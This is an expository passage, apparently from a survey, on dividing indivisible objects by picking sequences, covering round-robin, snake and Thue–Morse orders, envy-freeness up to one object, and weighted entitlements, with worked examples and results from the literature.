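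If a bundle's value is the sum of its objects' values, one bundle dominates another exactly when it is worth at least as much under all positive values that fit the ranking. Dominance guarantees this because each object in the first bundle is worth at least as much as the one matched with it in the second. When dominance fails, Bogomolnaia (2025), in *Ordinal fair division under quotas*, constructs values that make the second bundle worth more. For example, {a, d} does not dominate {b, c} because Ann prefers c, the second-best object in {b, c}, to d, the second-best in {a, d}. If c and every object she ranks above it are worth about 1 and all others are worth almost nothing, then {b, c} is worth about 2 and {a, d} about 1.

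Dominance leaves a larger share of pairs unranked as bundles grow. With four objects, {a, d} and {b, c} are the only incomparable pair among the 15 pairs of two-object bundles. With eight objects and bundles of four, 30% of pairs are incomparable. Adding up values also ignores how well objects go together. In an example from Coreno and Balbuzanov, a football team ranks two quarterbacks above a receiver. Dominance therefore ranks the pair of quarterbacks above one quarterback and the receiver, but the team prefers the quarterback and receiver.

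Below, an agent counts as envying another unless her own bundle dominates the other's. This standard is strict because it includes envy she would feel under only some of the values that fit her ranking.

### Efficient allocations and picking sequences

An allocation is dominance-efficient if no other allocation gives some agent a better bundle by this comparison and everyone else one at least as good. Brams and King (2005) showed in *Efficient Fair Division* that an allocation is dominance-efficient exactly when some picking sequence produces it.

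Bogomolnaia proves this by reducing it to the case where each agent receives one object. She starts with an allocation that assigns every object and replaces each agent with one stand-in for each object the agent holds. Each stand-in has the agent's ranking and holds one of the agent's objects.

1. Suppose another allocation dominates this one. It must give each agent as many objects as before, because a bundle can't dominate a larger one and there are no spare objects. Each agent can then give every stand-in an object at least as good as its old one, and at least one stand-in gets a better one. So the stand-ins' allocation wasn't Pareto efficient.
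2. Suppose instead that the stand-ins' allocation isn't Pareto efficient. If they make the improvement and each agent collects her stand-ins' objects, the new bundles dominate the old ones.
3. The original allocation is therefore dominance-efficient exactly when the stand-ins' allocation is Pareto efficient. With one object each, that is true exactly when some serial dictatorship produces it. Writing each agent's name in place of her stand-ins' turns the order of stand-ins into a picking sequence.

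Each agent gets one object per turn. So if the planner has fixed how many objects each agent must get, the efficient allocations are exactly those produced by sequences that give each agent that many turns. Bogomolnaia proves that this remains true when agents are indifferent between objects, with ties resolved as in a serial dictatorship.

Suppose Ann ranks a, b, c, d and Ben ranks b, c, d, a. The six sequences with two turns each lead to three allocations:

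| Sequences | Ann gets | Ben gets | Who envies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ann, Ben, Ben | a, b | c, d | Ben |
| Ann, Ben, Ann, Ben; or Ben, Ann, Ann, Ben | a, c | b, d | Nobody |
| Ann, Ben, Ben, Ann; or Ben, Ann, Ben, Ann; or Ben, Ben, Ann, Ann | a, d | b, c | Ann |

In the three other ways to give each of them two objects, Ben holds a. He ranks a last and Ann ranks it first, so both would gain if he traded it for either of her objects.

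Many planners want everyone to pick once per round. Aziz and colleagues show that such sequences can produce an allocation exactly when it is dominance-efficient, everyone gets the same number of objects, and everyone prefers her best object to anyone else's second-best, her second-best to anyone else's third-best, and so on. The last condition is necessary because the objects others take in later rounds are still available when an agent picks. The three conditions together are sufficient because the planner can treat everyone's best objects as one efficient allocation, everyone's second-best as another, and so on, and find an order for each round. In the table, giving {a, b} to Ann and {c, d} to Ben fails the last condition, since Ben prefers Ann's second-best object, b, to his own best, c.

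Round-robin uses the same order in every round, so these orders must also be compatible. Ann must come before Ben whenever Ben prefers her best object to his best, or her second-best to his second-best. A single order works exactly when these requirements don't form a loop.

Partial goals are again harder to check than complete allocations. Aziz and colleagues prove that when everyone gets three or more objects, it is NP-complete to decide whether some sequence in rounds gives a particular agent all her favourites. The problem can be solved in polynomial time when everyone gets two.

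### When the strength of preferences counts

A dominance-efficient allocation may still leave room for a trade that helps everyone. In an example from Chernulich and Yenmez, two agents both rank a, b, c, d and pick in the order Ann, Ben, Ben, Ann. Ann gets {a, d} and Ben gets {b, c}. Their values are:

| | a | b | c | d | {a, d} | {b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
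| Ben | 100 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 101 | 5 |

If they swapped bundles, Ann's value would rise from 4.5 to 5 and Ben's from 5 to 101. The planner can't see this from the rankings, which are identical and don't show which bundle either agent prefers.

*Efficiency and Sequenceability in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Additive Preferences* (Bouveret and Lemaître, 2016) shows that when agents' values are additive, every Pareto-efficient allocation results from some picking sequence. Every such allocation is also dominance-efficient, because an allocation that dominated it would raise at least one agent's total value and lower nobody's.

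A planner who knows the values can therefore look for a better sequence. Aziz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2015), in *Welfare of Sequential Allocation Mechanisms for Indivisible Goods*, give a way to reach the highest total value. The planner sorts the objects by the highest value any agent places on them, from highest to lowest, and gives each object's turn to the agent who values it most. In the example, Ben picks first because he values a at 100. If the ties over b and c go to Ann, the sequence is Ben, Ann, Ann, Ben, which produces the swapped allocation. This method can give one agent every turn, but a computer can also quickly find the best sequence that gives all agents the same number of turns.

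A planner who knows only the agents' rankings can rule out mutually beneficial trades of equal numbers of objects by letting each agent take all her objects at once. If Ann picks twice and then Ben picks twice, Ann gets her two favourite objects, a and b, so no other pair is worth more to her. Ben gets c and d. Trades of unequal numbers may still help both agents. If c and d together are worth more than b to Ann but less than b to Ben, both gain when she gives him b for c and d. The larger drawback is envy, because Ben gets the two worst objects when he and Ann have the same ranking.

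### Envy up to one object

As with one object each, two agents with the same ranking can't both be free of envy. EF1 was of little use in that case, but it is more demanding here. It requires Ben's bundle to dominate Ann's after some single object is removed from hers, so Ann can have at most one more object than Ben.

Round-robin always satisfies EF1. Suppose Ann and Ben share six objects, both rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and Ann picks first in every round:

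| Round | Ann takes | Ben takes | Ann's next pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | c | d | e |
| 3 | e | f | – |

Ben took b while c was still available, and d while e was still available, so he prefers b to c and d to e. If Ann's first pick is removed, each of her other objects can be paired with the object Ben took just before it, which he likes better. The same pairing works for any rankings and any number of agents. If the objects run out after Ann has had an extra turn, her last object is paired with Ben's last. Ann never envies Ben, since she picks before him in every round.

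The proof requires only that Ben's first turn come before Ann's second, his second before her third, and so on. Every sequence in which all agents pick once per round therefore satisfies EF1, even if the order changes between rounds, though the order affects how much envy remains. No other sequence guarantees EF1. For example, if Ann had two turns before Ben's first and they had the same ranking, she would still hold an object better than any of his after one of hers was removed.

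An allocation can satisfy EF1 and still be very unequal. Bogomolnaia gives the example of one diamond and many rocks, where the object that EF1 disregards may be the only one worth having. She also argues that removing an object makes little sense when each agent must get a fixed number, and that it works differently for chores than for goods. Under her alternative, Ben must not envy Ann once he imagines upgrading one of his objects to match the best of hers. This is stronger than EF1, and round-robin satisfies it when everyone gets equally many objects. In the table, Ben would replace f with something as good as a. His bundle would then be as good as {a, b, d}, which dominates Ann's {a, c, e} by the same pairing as before. The test also works for chores because it depends only on differences between objects.

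### Two characterizations

Two papers from 2026 show which conditions single out rules of this kind. Neither characterization requires agents to have a reason to be honest.

| | Coreno and Balbuzanov | Chernulich and Yenmez |
|---|---|---|
| Rules singled out | Round-robin with a given order | All fixed picking sequences |
| Set of objects | May change | Fixed |
| Conditions on fairness | Respect for the order, EF1 | None |
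| Other conditions | Non-wastefulness, resource monotonicity | Non-wastefulness, neutrality, object-wise monotonicity |

The same example works for both. Ann ranks the objects a, b, c, d from best to worst; Ben ranks them c, d, b, a; and Cal ranks them a, d, c, b. Under round-robin, Ann picks first, Ben second and Cal third, and then the order repeats. Ann takes a, Ben takes c, Cal takes d because a is gone, and Ann takes b in the second round.

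#### Adding objects one at a time

Coreno and Balbuzanov start from an order of the agents. A rule respects the order if no agent envies anyone below her in it, as in Svensson's weak fairness. Non-wastefulness here means that the rule assigns every object. Resource monotonicity requires that nobody end up with a worse bundle when more objects become available. To show that these conditions and EF1 imply round-robin, they add the objects in the order in which the agents would pick them:

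1. If a is the only object, somebody must get it. It has to be Ann, who would otherwise envy someone below her.
2. When c becomes available, Ann must keep a, because she likes c less. If she got c as well, she would have two objects and the others none, which violates EF1. If Cal got it, Ben would envy someone below him. So Ben gets c.
3. When d becomes available, Ann keeps a and Ben keeps c. Ann can't get d, because Cal would have nothing and she would have two objects. Ben can't get it, because he would have more objects than Ann, who is above him. So Cal gets d.
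4. When b becomes available, everyone keeps what they have. If Ben or Cal got b, he would have more objects than Ann, so it goes to her.

The last three conditions in this argument are all needed, as is respect for the order:

- Without non-wastefulness, the planner could leave every object unassigned.
- Without EF1, she could give everything to the agent at the top.
- Without respect for the order, she could use a snake, which reverses the order every round.
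- Without resource monotonicity, she could depart from round-robin in isolated cases. Suppose Ann ranks a, b, c and Ben ranks b, c, a. The planner could give Ann {a, b} and Ben {c}, which satisfies the other conditions. But if c weren't there, round-robin would give Ben b, so he loses from the arrival of another object.

The conditions suit a sports league that wants close contests, because the weakest team picks first and EF1 limits how much help it gets. Coreno and Balbuzanov cite the 2003 NBA draft, where LeBron James, Chris Bosh and Dwyane Wade were all among the first five picks. If each team had taken all its players in one turn, the Cleveland Cavaliers could have signed several future stars at once. Resource monotonicity matters more when people divide an estate, since it means no heir can gain by destroying part of it.

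#### Reading the sequence off a shared ranking

Chernulich and Yenmez start from three conditions rather than an order. The first two are non-wastefulness and neutrality, which means that relabelling the objects only relabels the result. The third, object-wise monotonicity, requires the allocation to stay the same when the agents' rankings change, provided that everything an agent ranked below an object she receives stays below it.

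They prove that a rule satisfies all three conditions exactly when a fixed picking sequence generates it. Every such sequence satisfies them, and the converse takes four steps:

1. Suppose all agents have the same ranking. Somebody gets the best object, somebody gets the second best, and so on. Writing down their names gives a sequence. By neutrality, it is the same for every shared ranking. In the example, let it be Ann, Ben, Cal, Ann.
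2. Return to the agents' actual rankings and let them pick in this sequence. They take a, c, d and b, in that order.
3. Now imagine that everyone ranked the objects a, c, d, b. By the first step, the rule would give a to Ann, c to Ben, d to Cal and b to Ann, which is what they picked.
4. Change the imagined ranking back to the actual ones. Ben took c when d and b were still available, so he really does prefer it to both. The same is true of every other pick and the objects left after it. Nothing therefore moves above an object that its owner had ranked higher, and by monotonicity the allocation doesn't change.

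So the rule gives the agents exactly what they would have picked. The main step of the argument uses monotonicity to extend the sequence from the case where all rankings agree to every other case.

The monotonicity condition has to apply to objects rather than bundles. Suppose the picking order is Ann, Ben, Ann, and Ann ranks the objects a, b, c while Ben ranks them a, c, b. Ann gets {a, b}. If she ranks b above a instead, she takes b first, Ben takes a, and she ends up with {b, c}. Her favourite pair is still {a, b}, so a condition defined only on bundles would require her to keep it. Object-wise monotonicity allows the change because a has fallen below b in her ranking.

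This theorem covers very unfair sequences, including those in which one agent has every turn. Adding EF1 and respect for an order narrows these to round-robin, because EF1 forces the turns into rounds and respect for the order sets the picking order within each round. This derivation doesn't need resource monotonicity or any comparison between different sets of objects.

### Rounds without a fixed order

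A fixed sequence may miss an envy-free allocation even with two agents and four objects. When Ann ranks the objects a, b, c, d and Ben ranks them b, c, d, a, only two sequences avoid envy: Ann, Ben, Ann, Ben and Ben, Ann, Ann, Ben. If the agents swapped rankings, both sequences would leave envy and the planner would have to swap the agents' turns too, so no single sequence works in both cases.

Brams, Kilgour and Klamler (2014), in *How to Divide Things Fairly*, propose a sequential algorithm that gives everyone one object per round without any order of the agents. It looks at everyone's first choices, then at their top two, then their top three, and so on. As soon as everyone can have a different unassigned object from this part of their rankings, it assigns one to each and continues from there. With Ann's and Ben's original rankings, it works like this:

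1. Their first choices differ, so Ann gets a and Ben gets b.
2. Among their top two choices, only c is left, and only Ben has it there. The algorithm has to look further.
3. Among their top three, Ann has c, and Ben has c and d. Ann gets c and Ben gets d.

The result is the envy-free allocation. If the objects in a round can be assigned in several ways, the algorithm follows all of them. The planner then chooses a result that is dominance-efficient and, if possible, envy-free.

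This choice can affect whether agents would gain by swapping objects afterwards. Suppose Ann ranks eight objects from a to h in alphabetical order, and Ben ranks them g, h, a, b, c, e, d, f. After two rounds, Ann has a and b, and Ben has g and h. In the third round, Ben gets c, and Ann can get d or e. In the last round, Ben gets whichever of d and e is left, and Ann gets f. If Ann has e and Ben has d, both would gain by swapping them.

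#### Why it finds an envy-free allocation for two agents

With two agents and an even number of objects, an agent avoids envy exactly when the best object she receives is her first choice, her second-best is among her top three, her third-best is among her top five, and so on. If her second-best were only her fourth choice, the other agent would have two of her top three, and she would prefer both to her own second-best.

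This rules out envy-free allocations whenever the agents have the same three favourites, in whatever order. One of them gets at most one of the three, so the second-best object she receives is her fourth choice or lower. The same reasoning applies to any odd number of favourites, so an envy-free allocation can exist only if the agents' first choices differ, their sets of three favourites differ, their sets of five differ, and so on. Brams, Kilgour and Klamler (2013), in *Two-Person Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, prove that this condition is also sufficient.

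The sequential algorithm shows why. After one round, two objects are gone, so at least one of each agent's top three is still available. If both agents had only the same object left, their top threes would be identical, each made up of that object and the two already gone, which the condition excludes. So the algorithm can give the agents different objects from their top three. In the same way, it can give them objects from their top five in the third round, top seven in the fourth, and so on. Every allocation it finds is then envy-free. If one of them is inefficient, the agents can trade without creating envy, because each agent's bundle only gets better.

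If all rankings are equally likely, an envy-free allocation exists 58% of the time with four objects, 68% with six, 75% with eight and about 90% with twenty. As Brams and colleagues suspected in 2013, the chance approaches certainty as the number of objects grows, because two agents become very unlikely to have the same first or last choice, and even less likely to agree on any other odd-sized set of top objects, such as the top three. But people dividing up a household's belongings tend to have similar tastes, and if they agree on which object is worst, no allocation is envy-free.

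#### Limits

The sequential algorithm assigns every object even when envy is unavoidable. Suppose Ann ranks a, b, c, d, e, f and Ben ranks b, c, e, d, a, f. Ann gets a and c, and Ben gets b and e. One of them then gets d and the other gets f, the object both like least. The algorithm that Brams and colleagues proposed in 2013 would instead put d and f in a "contested pile", which the agents must divide in some other way. *Two-Person Fair Division of Indivisible Items when Envy-Freeness Is Impossible* (Brams, Kilgour and Klamler, 2021) revisits this problem.

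Since the sequential algorithm never takes an object back, it can also miss an allocation that is better for the worse-off agent. Suppose Ann ranks the objects from a to h, and Ben ranks them h, g, f, c, b, a, e, d. The algorithm gives Ann her top four, and Ben gets his top three and e, his seventh choice. If Ann traded c for Ben's e, neither would have anything below their fifth choice. With seven points for a first choice, six for a second and so on, the lower of their two scores would rise from 19 to 20. This allocation is also efficient and envy-free, but the algorithm gives Ann c in the third round, before it has determined what Ben will get.

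With three agents, the algorithm can miss an envy-free allocation altogether. In an example from Brams and colleagues, the agents rank nine objects as follows:

| | Ranking | Algorithm gives | Envy-free alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h, i | a, b, f | a, b, g |
| Ben | e, h, a, b, f, g, c, d, i | e, h, g | e, h, f |
| Cal | c, d, i, a, b, e, f, g, h | c, d, i | c, d, i |

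Ben envies Ann under the algorithm because her three objects are his third, fourth and fifth choices, while the worst object he receives is his sixth. If they exchanged f and g, Ben would no longer envy Ann. But g is Ann's seventh choice, and the algorithm stops as soon as it can give everyone one of their top six.

An agent who knows the others' rankings can also manipulate the algorithm. Brams and colleagues recommend it mainly for dividing many small items, such as places on committees. If a divorcing couple both want the house and little else matters as much, giving them equal numbers of objects won't prevent envy, and they may do better to sell the house and share the money.

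## Which sequence of turns leaves the least envy

Every sequence in which all agents pick once per round satisfies EF1, so a planner can't use EF1 to choose the order of turns within the rounds. That order matters most when agents want the same things, because those who pick late are then left with items they like less.

### Two agents with the same ranking

Suppose Ann and Ben both rank eight objects from 1, the best, to 8, the worst. Chernulich and Yenmez compare round-robin, the snake and the Thue–Morse order for this case. The Thue–Morse order starts with AB, followed by a copy with the letters swapped, which gives ABBA. Adding a swapped copy of ABBA gives ABBABAAB.

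| | Round-robin | Snake | Thue–Morse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | ABABABAB | ABBAABBA | ABBABAAB |
| Ann gets | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 4, 6, 7 |
| Ben gets | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 5, 8 |
| Sums of ranks (Ann, Ben) | 16, 20 | 18, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Sums of squared ranks | 84, 120 | 106, 98 | 102, 102 |
| Who leads at each step | A, A, A, A | A, B, A, B | A, B, B, A |

For the last row, compare the agents' best objects, then their second-best and so on. The leader is whoever has the better one.

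Counting cases of envy is misleading here. Under round-robin, Ann's bundle dominates Ben's, so only Ben envies Ann. Under the other two sequences, neither bundle dominates, so by the strict standard each agent counts as envying the other. But Ben is certain to envy Ann under round-robin, whereas under the other sequences whether he does depends on how quickly the objects' values fall. The size of the envy is more informative, but measuring it requires an assumption about values.

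If the objects are worth 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1, round-robin gives Ann 20 and Ben 16, while the snake and the Thue–Morse order give them 18 each. If values fall faster at the top, say 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4, 1, the snake gives Ann 106 and Ben 98, but the Thue–Morse order gives them 102 each. Its totals are equal whenever value is a quadratic function of rank, because Ann's ranks and Ben's ranks have the same sum, and so do their squared ranks. With sixteen objects, the sums of their cubed ranks are equal too. If object 1 is worth more than all the others together and Ann takes it, Ben envies her under any sequence.

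There is a little evidence on how values fall in practice. Bouveret and colleagues asked 54 people online to rate twelve ice-cream flavours from 0 to 100. On average, people gave their favourite 91.4, their second choice 76.6, their third 68.2 and their last 5.3. If Ann and Ben shared twelve objects with these average values, round-robin would give them 273.8 and 222.4, a snake 249.4 and 246.8, and the Thue–Morse order 250.3 and 245.9. So abandoning round-robin matters a lot, but the choice between the other two orders hardly matters. The averages hide the fact that some people's values fell much faster than others'.

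Chernulich and Yenmez prefer the snake because the lead changes at every step, whereas Ben leads twice in a row under the Thue–Morse order. The snake also needs no running tally, since each agent can predict her next turn from her last one. They describe the choice as normative and accept that the Thue–Morse order equalizes more under some assumptions about values. The National Fantasy Football Championship, a high-stakes contest, departs from the snake by repeating the second round's order in the third. With two players and four rounds, this produces the Thue–Morse order. The contest made the change when the first pick gave a dominant advantage.

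A fourth sequence does best when fairness is measured by the maximin share, which is the most an agent could secure by dividing all the objects into as many bundles as there are agents and keeping the worst bundle. In *Comparing the Fairness of Recursively Balanced Picking Sequences*, Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2025) work out what fraction of this share each sequence in rounds guarantees. Giving the agent who picks last in round one the first turn in every later round achieves the best guarantee. With two agents and eight objects, that gives ABBABABA. Round-robin has the worst guarantee, and so does the snake once there are at least 3n − 1 objects for n agents (five objects for two agents).

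The snake does badly if, for example, object 1 is worth 4, the next four are worth 1 each and the rest are worthless. By putting object 1 in one bundle and the next four in the other, Ben could secure 4 whichever bundle he received. Under the snake, the only valuable objects he gets are 2 and 3, worth 2 in total. ABBABABA gives him objects 2, 3 and 5, worth 3. The Thue–Morse order also gives him 3 here, but if object 1 is worth 6 and the next six are worth 1 each, it gives him only 3 of the 6 he could secure, while ABBABABA gives him 4.

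Celine and colleagues also look at the agent who ends up with the least value. If all agents have the same values, round-robin never leaves that agent better off than another sequence in rounds with the same first round would. It can do so when the agents share only a ranking. Suppose Ann picks first and values four objects at 6, 4, 3 and 2, while Ben values them at 10, 8, 2 and 1. Round-robin gives each agent a total of 9. A snake gives Ann 8 and Ben 10, because Ben gets the third object and Ann gets the fourth.

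In the worst case, this measure doesn't distinguish between sequences in rounds. For any such sequence, there are values for which another sequence with the same first round would give the worst-off agent up to min(m − n + 1, n) times as much, where m is the number of objects and n the number of agents. For Ann and Ben, that is twice as much. With ten agents and a hundred objects, the factor is 10, or 4 if the alternative must also run in rounds. Celine and colleagues hold the first round fixed because the factor would otherwise have no limit. If Ben wants only object 1 and Ann takes it first, he gets nothing of value, whatever happens later.

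### When the objects don't divide evenly

Suppose three fans share tickets to seven games, which they all rank from 1 to 7. One of them must get a third ticket. In round-robin and the snake, it goes to Ann, who also picks first. Chernulich and Yenmez propose what they call a block-snake, which gives the third ticket to Cal, the fan drawn last, and compensates the other two by letting them pick before him in every round.

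| | Turns | Ann gets | Ben gets | Cal gets | No envy toward larger bundles | Alternating advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | ABC, ABC, A | 1, 4, 7 | 2, 5 | 3, 6 | No | No |
| Snake | ABC, CBA, A | 1, 6, 7 | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | No | Yes |
| Block-snake | ABC, BAC, C | 1, 5 | 2, 4 | 3, 6, 7 | Yes | Yes |

All three satisfy EF1. The last two columns refer to the principles behind the proposal:

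- *No envy toward larger bundles.* An agent with fewer objects must not envy a larger bundle after losing any one of its objects, even the least attractive one. Under the snake, Ben has 2 and 5. Without ticket 7, Ann still has 1 and 6, and Ben's bundle doesn't dominate hers because 1 is better than 2.
- *Alternating advantage.* When everyone has the same ranking, two agents with equally many objects must take turns leading, step by step. Under round-robin, Ben is ahead of Cal at both steps.

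Together with EF1, these principles leave only one kind of sequence. If all the rankings are the same, whoever picks first gets the best object, whoever picks second gets the next best, and so on, so a condition on bundles is also a condition on turns. EF1 divides the turns into rounds. The first principle requires agents with fewer objects to pick before the others in each round, since each of their objects must be better than the matching one in a larger bundle. The second principle reverses the order within each group from one round to the next. A lottery decides the draw, which is all that remains open.

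The two new principles don't always imply EF1. If Ann gets two of five objects and Ben gets three, the sequence AABBB satisfies both principles. Ann has the two best objects and envies none of Ben's, and the second principle doesn't apply because the bundles differ in size. But Ben still envies Ann after she loses one object, because her remaining object is better than anything he has.

The block-snake can overcompensate the agent who gets fewer items. A Premier League club plays nineteen home league games, so two fans who share a season ticket get nine and ten. The block-snake lets the fan with nine pick first in every round. If both fans rank the games alike and value them at 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 1, that fan ends up with 99 points and the other with 91. A snake that starts with the same fan gives each of them 95. The other fan's tenth game is worth only one point, but the block-snake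 compensates for it in every round.

Chernulich and Yenmez reply that the extra game is a windfall nobody is owed, so they accept a rule that sometimes leaves its recipient worse off than others. Their guarantee also holds whatever the extra game is worth. They think compensation is still needed despite the lottery, because people compare the bundles they actually receive.

This reply is stronger when tastes differ. Chernulich and Yenmez simulated several ways of valuing the objects and compared the average value each group received. The table shows their results for seven tickets and three fans, as a percentage of a fair share (a third of the tickets' total value). A positive number means fans with two tickets did better than the fan with three.

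| | Same values, equally spaced | Same values, each 30% below the last | Independent random values | Partly shared random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | −42.9 | −64.9 | −41.3 | −42.4 |
| Snake | −10.7 | −39.1 | −20.7 | −23.7 |
| Block-snake | +21.4 | +35.9 | −9.5 | −6.9 |

When the fans have different tastes, Cal can still find a ticket he likes at the end, so the extra ticket is worth more to him. He comes out ahead in more than 60% of the simulated draws despite picking last in every round. When the fans agree, the last ticket is the one nobody wants, and it is worth less than early turns. With nineteen games, two fans and random values, the choice of order matters less. When values are independent, the average gap between the fans, regardless of who is ahead, is 10.5% under the block-snake and 10.6% under both the snake and the Thue–Morse order.

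So the block-snake looks best for groups whose members get only a few objects each and want different things. Two fans with the same taste who are sharing nineteen games have good reason to use the snake that gives them 95 each.

### When agents must receive different numbers of objects

Sometimes the number of objects each agent receives is fixed in advance. In an example from Bogomolnaia's July 2025 paper, a part-time instructor has to teach two courses and a full-time one has to teach four. Comparing totals would make little sense, so each instructor compares the average quality of her own courses with the average quality of the other's. As before, an agent may imagine upgrading one of her objects to match the best one in the other bundle. The allocation is fair "up to one upgrade" if, after such an upgrade, no agent would envy another under any values consistent with her ranking.

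Bogomolnaia shows how to build a queue that guarantees this. The next turn always goes to the agent for whom (turns so far + 1)/quota is smallest. Suppose Ann must get five objects, Ben three and Cal two. Each agent's turns then have these numbers:

| | 1st turn | 2nd turn | 3rd turn | 4th turn | 5th turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | | |
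| Cal | 0.5 | 1 | | | |

Sorted from smallest to largest, the numbers give the queue Ann, Ben, Ann, Cal, Ann, Ben, Ann, followed by one last turn for each agent. The last turns can come in any order because they all have the number 1, and the choice of order can narrow the gap between the agents' averages. If everyone ranks the ten objects alike, with values from 10 down to 1, ending with Ann, Ben, Cal gives them averages of 6.2, 5.3 and 4. Ending with Cal, Ben, Ann instead gives Ann 5.8, Ben 5.3 and Cal 5.

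The queue works because nobody gets far ahead in the share of their quota they have used. Whenever Ann takes a turn, her number is no larger than the number for Cal's next turn. So with one extra turn, Cal would always have used at least as large a share of his quota as Ann has of hers. The imagined upgrade stands in for that extra turn.

Other queues fail the test for some rankings. Suppose Ann had the first three turns, and everyone valued the same three objects at 1 each and the rest at 0. Ann would take all three, so her five objects would have an average value of 0.6. Even after an upgrade, Ben would have only one of them among his three objects, for an average of 0.33. When quotas are equal, a queue passes the test exactly when everyone picks once per round.

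The rule for choosing who picks next is the same as Jefferson's method of sharing out parliamentary seats, which gives each new seat to the state with the largest value of population/(seats so far + 1). If we replace populations with quotas and seats with turns, the agent with the largest value of this fraction is also the one with the smallest value of Bogomolnaia's fraction.

For the seven tickets, this rule almost reverses the block-snake. With quotas of two, two and three, Cal has the smallest number, 1/3, and picks first. One possible queue is Cal, Ann, Ben, Cal, Ben, Ann, Cal. If the fans rank the games alike and the values are equally spaced, everyone's tickets have an average value of 4. But Cal's total is 12 and the others get 8 each, whereas under the block-snake Cal gets 8 and the others get 10 each. A planner has to decide whether a larger bundle is good luck to compensate for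 or a quota to fill with objects of equal quality. For work shifts, the second view seems more natural.

The order of turns also depends on how the test allows for envy. Bogomolnaia considers letting an agent imagine the other bundle made worse instead of her own made better. The next turn then goes to the agent with the smallest value of (turns so far)/quota. In the example, this moves each agent's final turn to the front, so everyone picks once before Ann picks again. This rule is better for agents with small quotas.

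#### Entitlements to value

Agents may instead be entitled to different shares of the total value, rather than to fixed numbers of objects. An heir entitled to twice as much as another could get one valuable painting or several cheap ones. *Picking Sequences and Monotonicity in Weighted Fair Division* (Chakraborty, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2021) studies sequences for this case. Each turn goes to the agent with the smallest f(t)/w, where w is her entitlement, t is the number of turns she has had and f depends on the method. Jefferson's method uses f(t) = t + 1.

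The formula looks like Bogomolnaia's, but it also determines how many objects each agent gets. With entitlements of 5, 3 and 2 and only three objects, Jefferson's method gives two to Ann, one to Ben and none to Cal. Under quotas, Cal would always get the number of objects set by Cal's quota.

*Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited* (2021) links the choice of f to how a test for envy adjusts the bundles being compared. The test subtracts a share x of one object's value from the envied bundle and adds the remaining 1 − x to the envious agent's own. For each x, the only method of this type that always passes is f(t) = t + 1 − x. Subtracting the whole object gives f(t) = t, adding the whole object gives Jefferson's method, f(t) = t + 1, and splitting the adjustment equally gives f(t) = t + 1/2. People who agree on the entitlements may therefore still disagree about the sequence,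 because they prefer different values of x.

Chakraborty and colleagues show that these methods never make an agent worse off when more objects become available. With three agents, however, all five traditional methods can make an agent worse off when her entitlement rises, because a larger entitlement moves her turns forward and picking earlier can hurt her.

For example, suppose Ann values four objects a, b, c and d at 10, 9, 8 and 1. Ben likes a best and then c, and Cal likes b best and then d. If they pick in the order Ben, Ann, Cal, Ann, then Ben takes a, Ann takes b, Cal takes d and Ann gets c, so Ann's total is 17. If Ann and Ben trade their first turns, Ann takes a, so Ben takes c instead and b is left for Cal. Ann then gets d, and her total is 11.

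### Choosing a sequence for its average result

A planner who knows nothing about the agents' rankings can still look for the sequence that works best on average. In Bouveret and Lang's (2011) *A General Elicitation-Free Protocol for Allocating Indivisible Goods*, the planner decides how much an object at each place in a ranking is worth, how likely each set of rankings is, and how to combine the agents' values into one measure, such as the total or the worst-off agent's value. Bouveret and Lang assume that a bundle's value is the sum of its objects' values.

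Kalinowski, Narodytska and Walsh (2013) show in *A Social Welfare Optimal Sequential Allocation Procedure* that, for two agents with equally spaced values and independent rankings, strict alternation (round-robin) gives the highest expected total for any number of objects. Expected total is the criterion that favours round-robin, but only by a tiny margin. The table shows what Ann and Ben can each expect from eight objects worth 1 to 8 when every ranking is equally likely. In the last two rows, each agent takes all their objects in one turn.

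| Turns | Ann expects | Ben expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 24.00 | 21.82 | 45.82 |
| ABBAABBA | 22.67 | 23.06 | 45.73 |
| ABBABAAB | 23.00 | 22.73 | 45.73 |
| AAABBBBB | 21.00 | 22.50 | 43.50 |
| AAAABBBB | 26.00 | 18.00 | 44.00 |

Switching from round-robin to the Thue–Morse order lowers the total by 0.2% and shrinks the gap between the agents from 2.18 to 0.27, so a planner who cares at all about equality should switch.

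Aziz and colleagues also report that, with equally spaced values and independent rankings, every sequence in rounds approaches the best possible expected result as the number of objects grows, both for the total value and for the worst-off agent. The order within rounds therefore matters mainly when there are few objects. In an unlucky individual case, though, alternation may reach only half the highest possible total.

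#### Later pickers take more at once

If each agent takes all her objects in one turn, nobody can gain by lying. Later agents have fewer objects to choose from, but letting them take more can partly make up for this. A constrained serial dictatorship fixes the order of the agents and the number of objects each one takes. Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Serial Dictatorships Can Be Fair*, look for the best number for each agent.

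The analysis assumes that all agents attach the same values to the places in their rankings and that the rankings come from a known distribution. It treats as worst off the agent who can expect the lowest value on average, before anyone knows the rankings. Protecting that agent is a weaker goal than protecting whoever turns out worst off in a particular case, since who that is also depends on who picks first.

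With equally spaced values and independent rankings, we can calculate what an agent can expect. Suppose she picks k of m objects when p are left. These p objects are, on average, evenly spread over her ranking, so she can expect

(m + 1)/(p + 1) × (kp − k(k − 1)/2).

For small cases, Bouveret and colleagues find the following best numbers. The last column applies the formula.

| Agents and objects | Goal | Objects per agent, in order | What the agents expect |
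|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 7 objects | Highest total | 3, 2, 2 | 18, 11.2, 8 |
| 3 agents, 7 objects | Best for the worst-off, or highest product | 2, 2, 3 | 13, 12, 12 |
| 4 agents, 10 objects | Best for the worst-off | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 19, 18.3, 17.3, 22 |
| 4 agents, 10 objects | Highest product | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 19, 18.3, 23.6, 16.5 |

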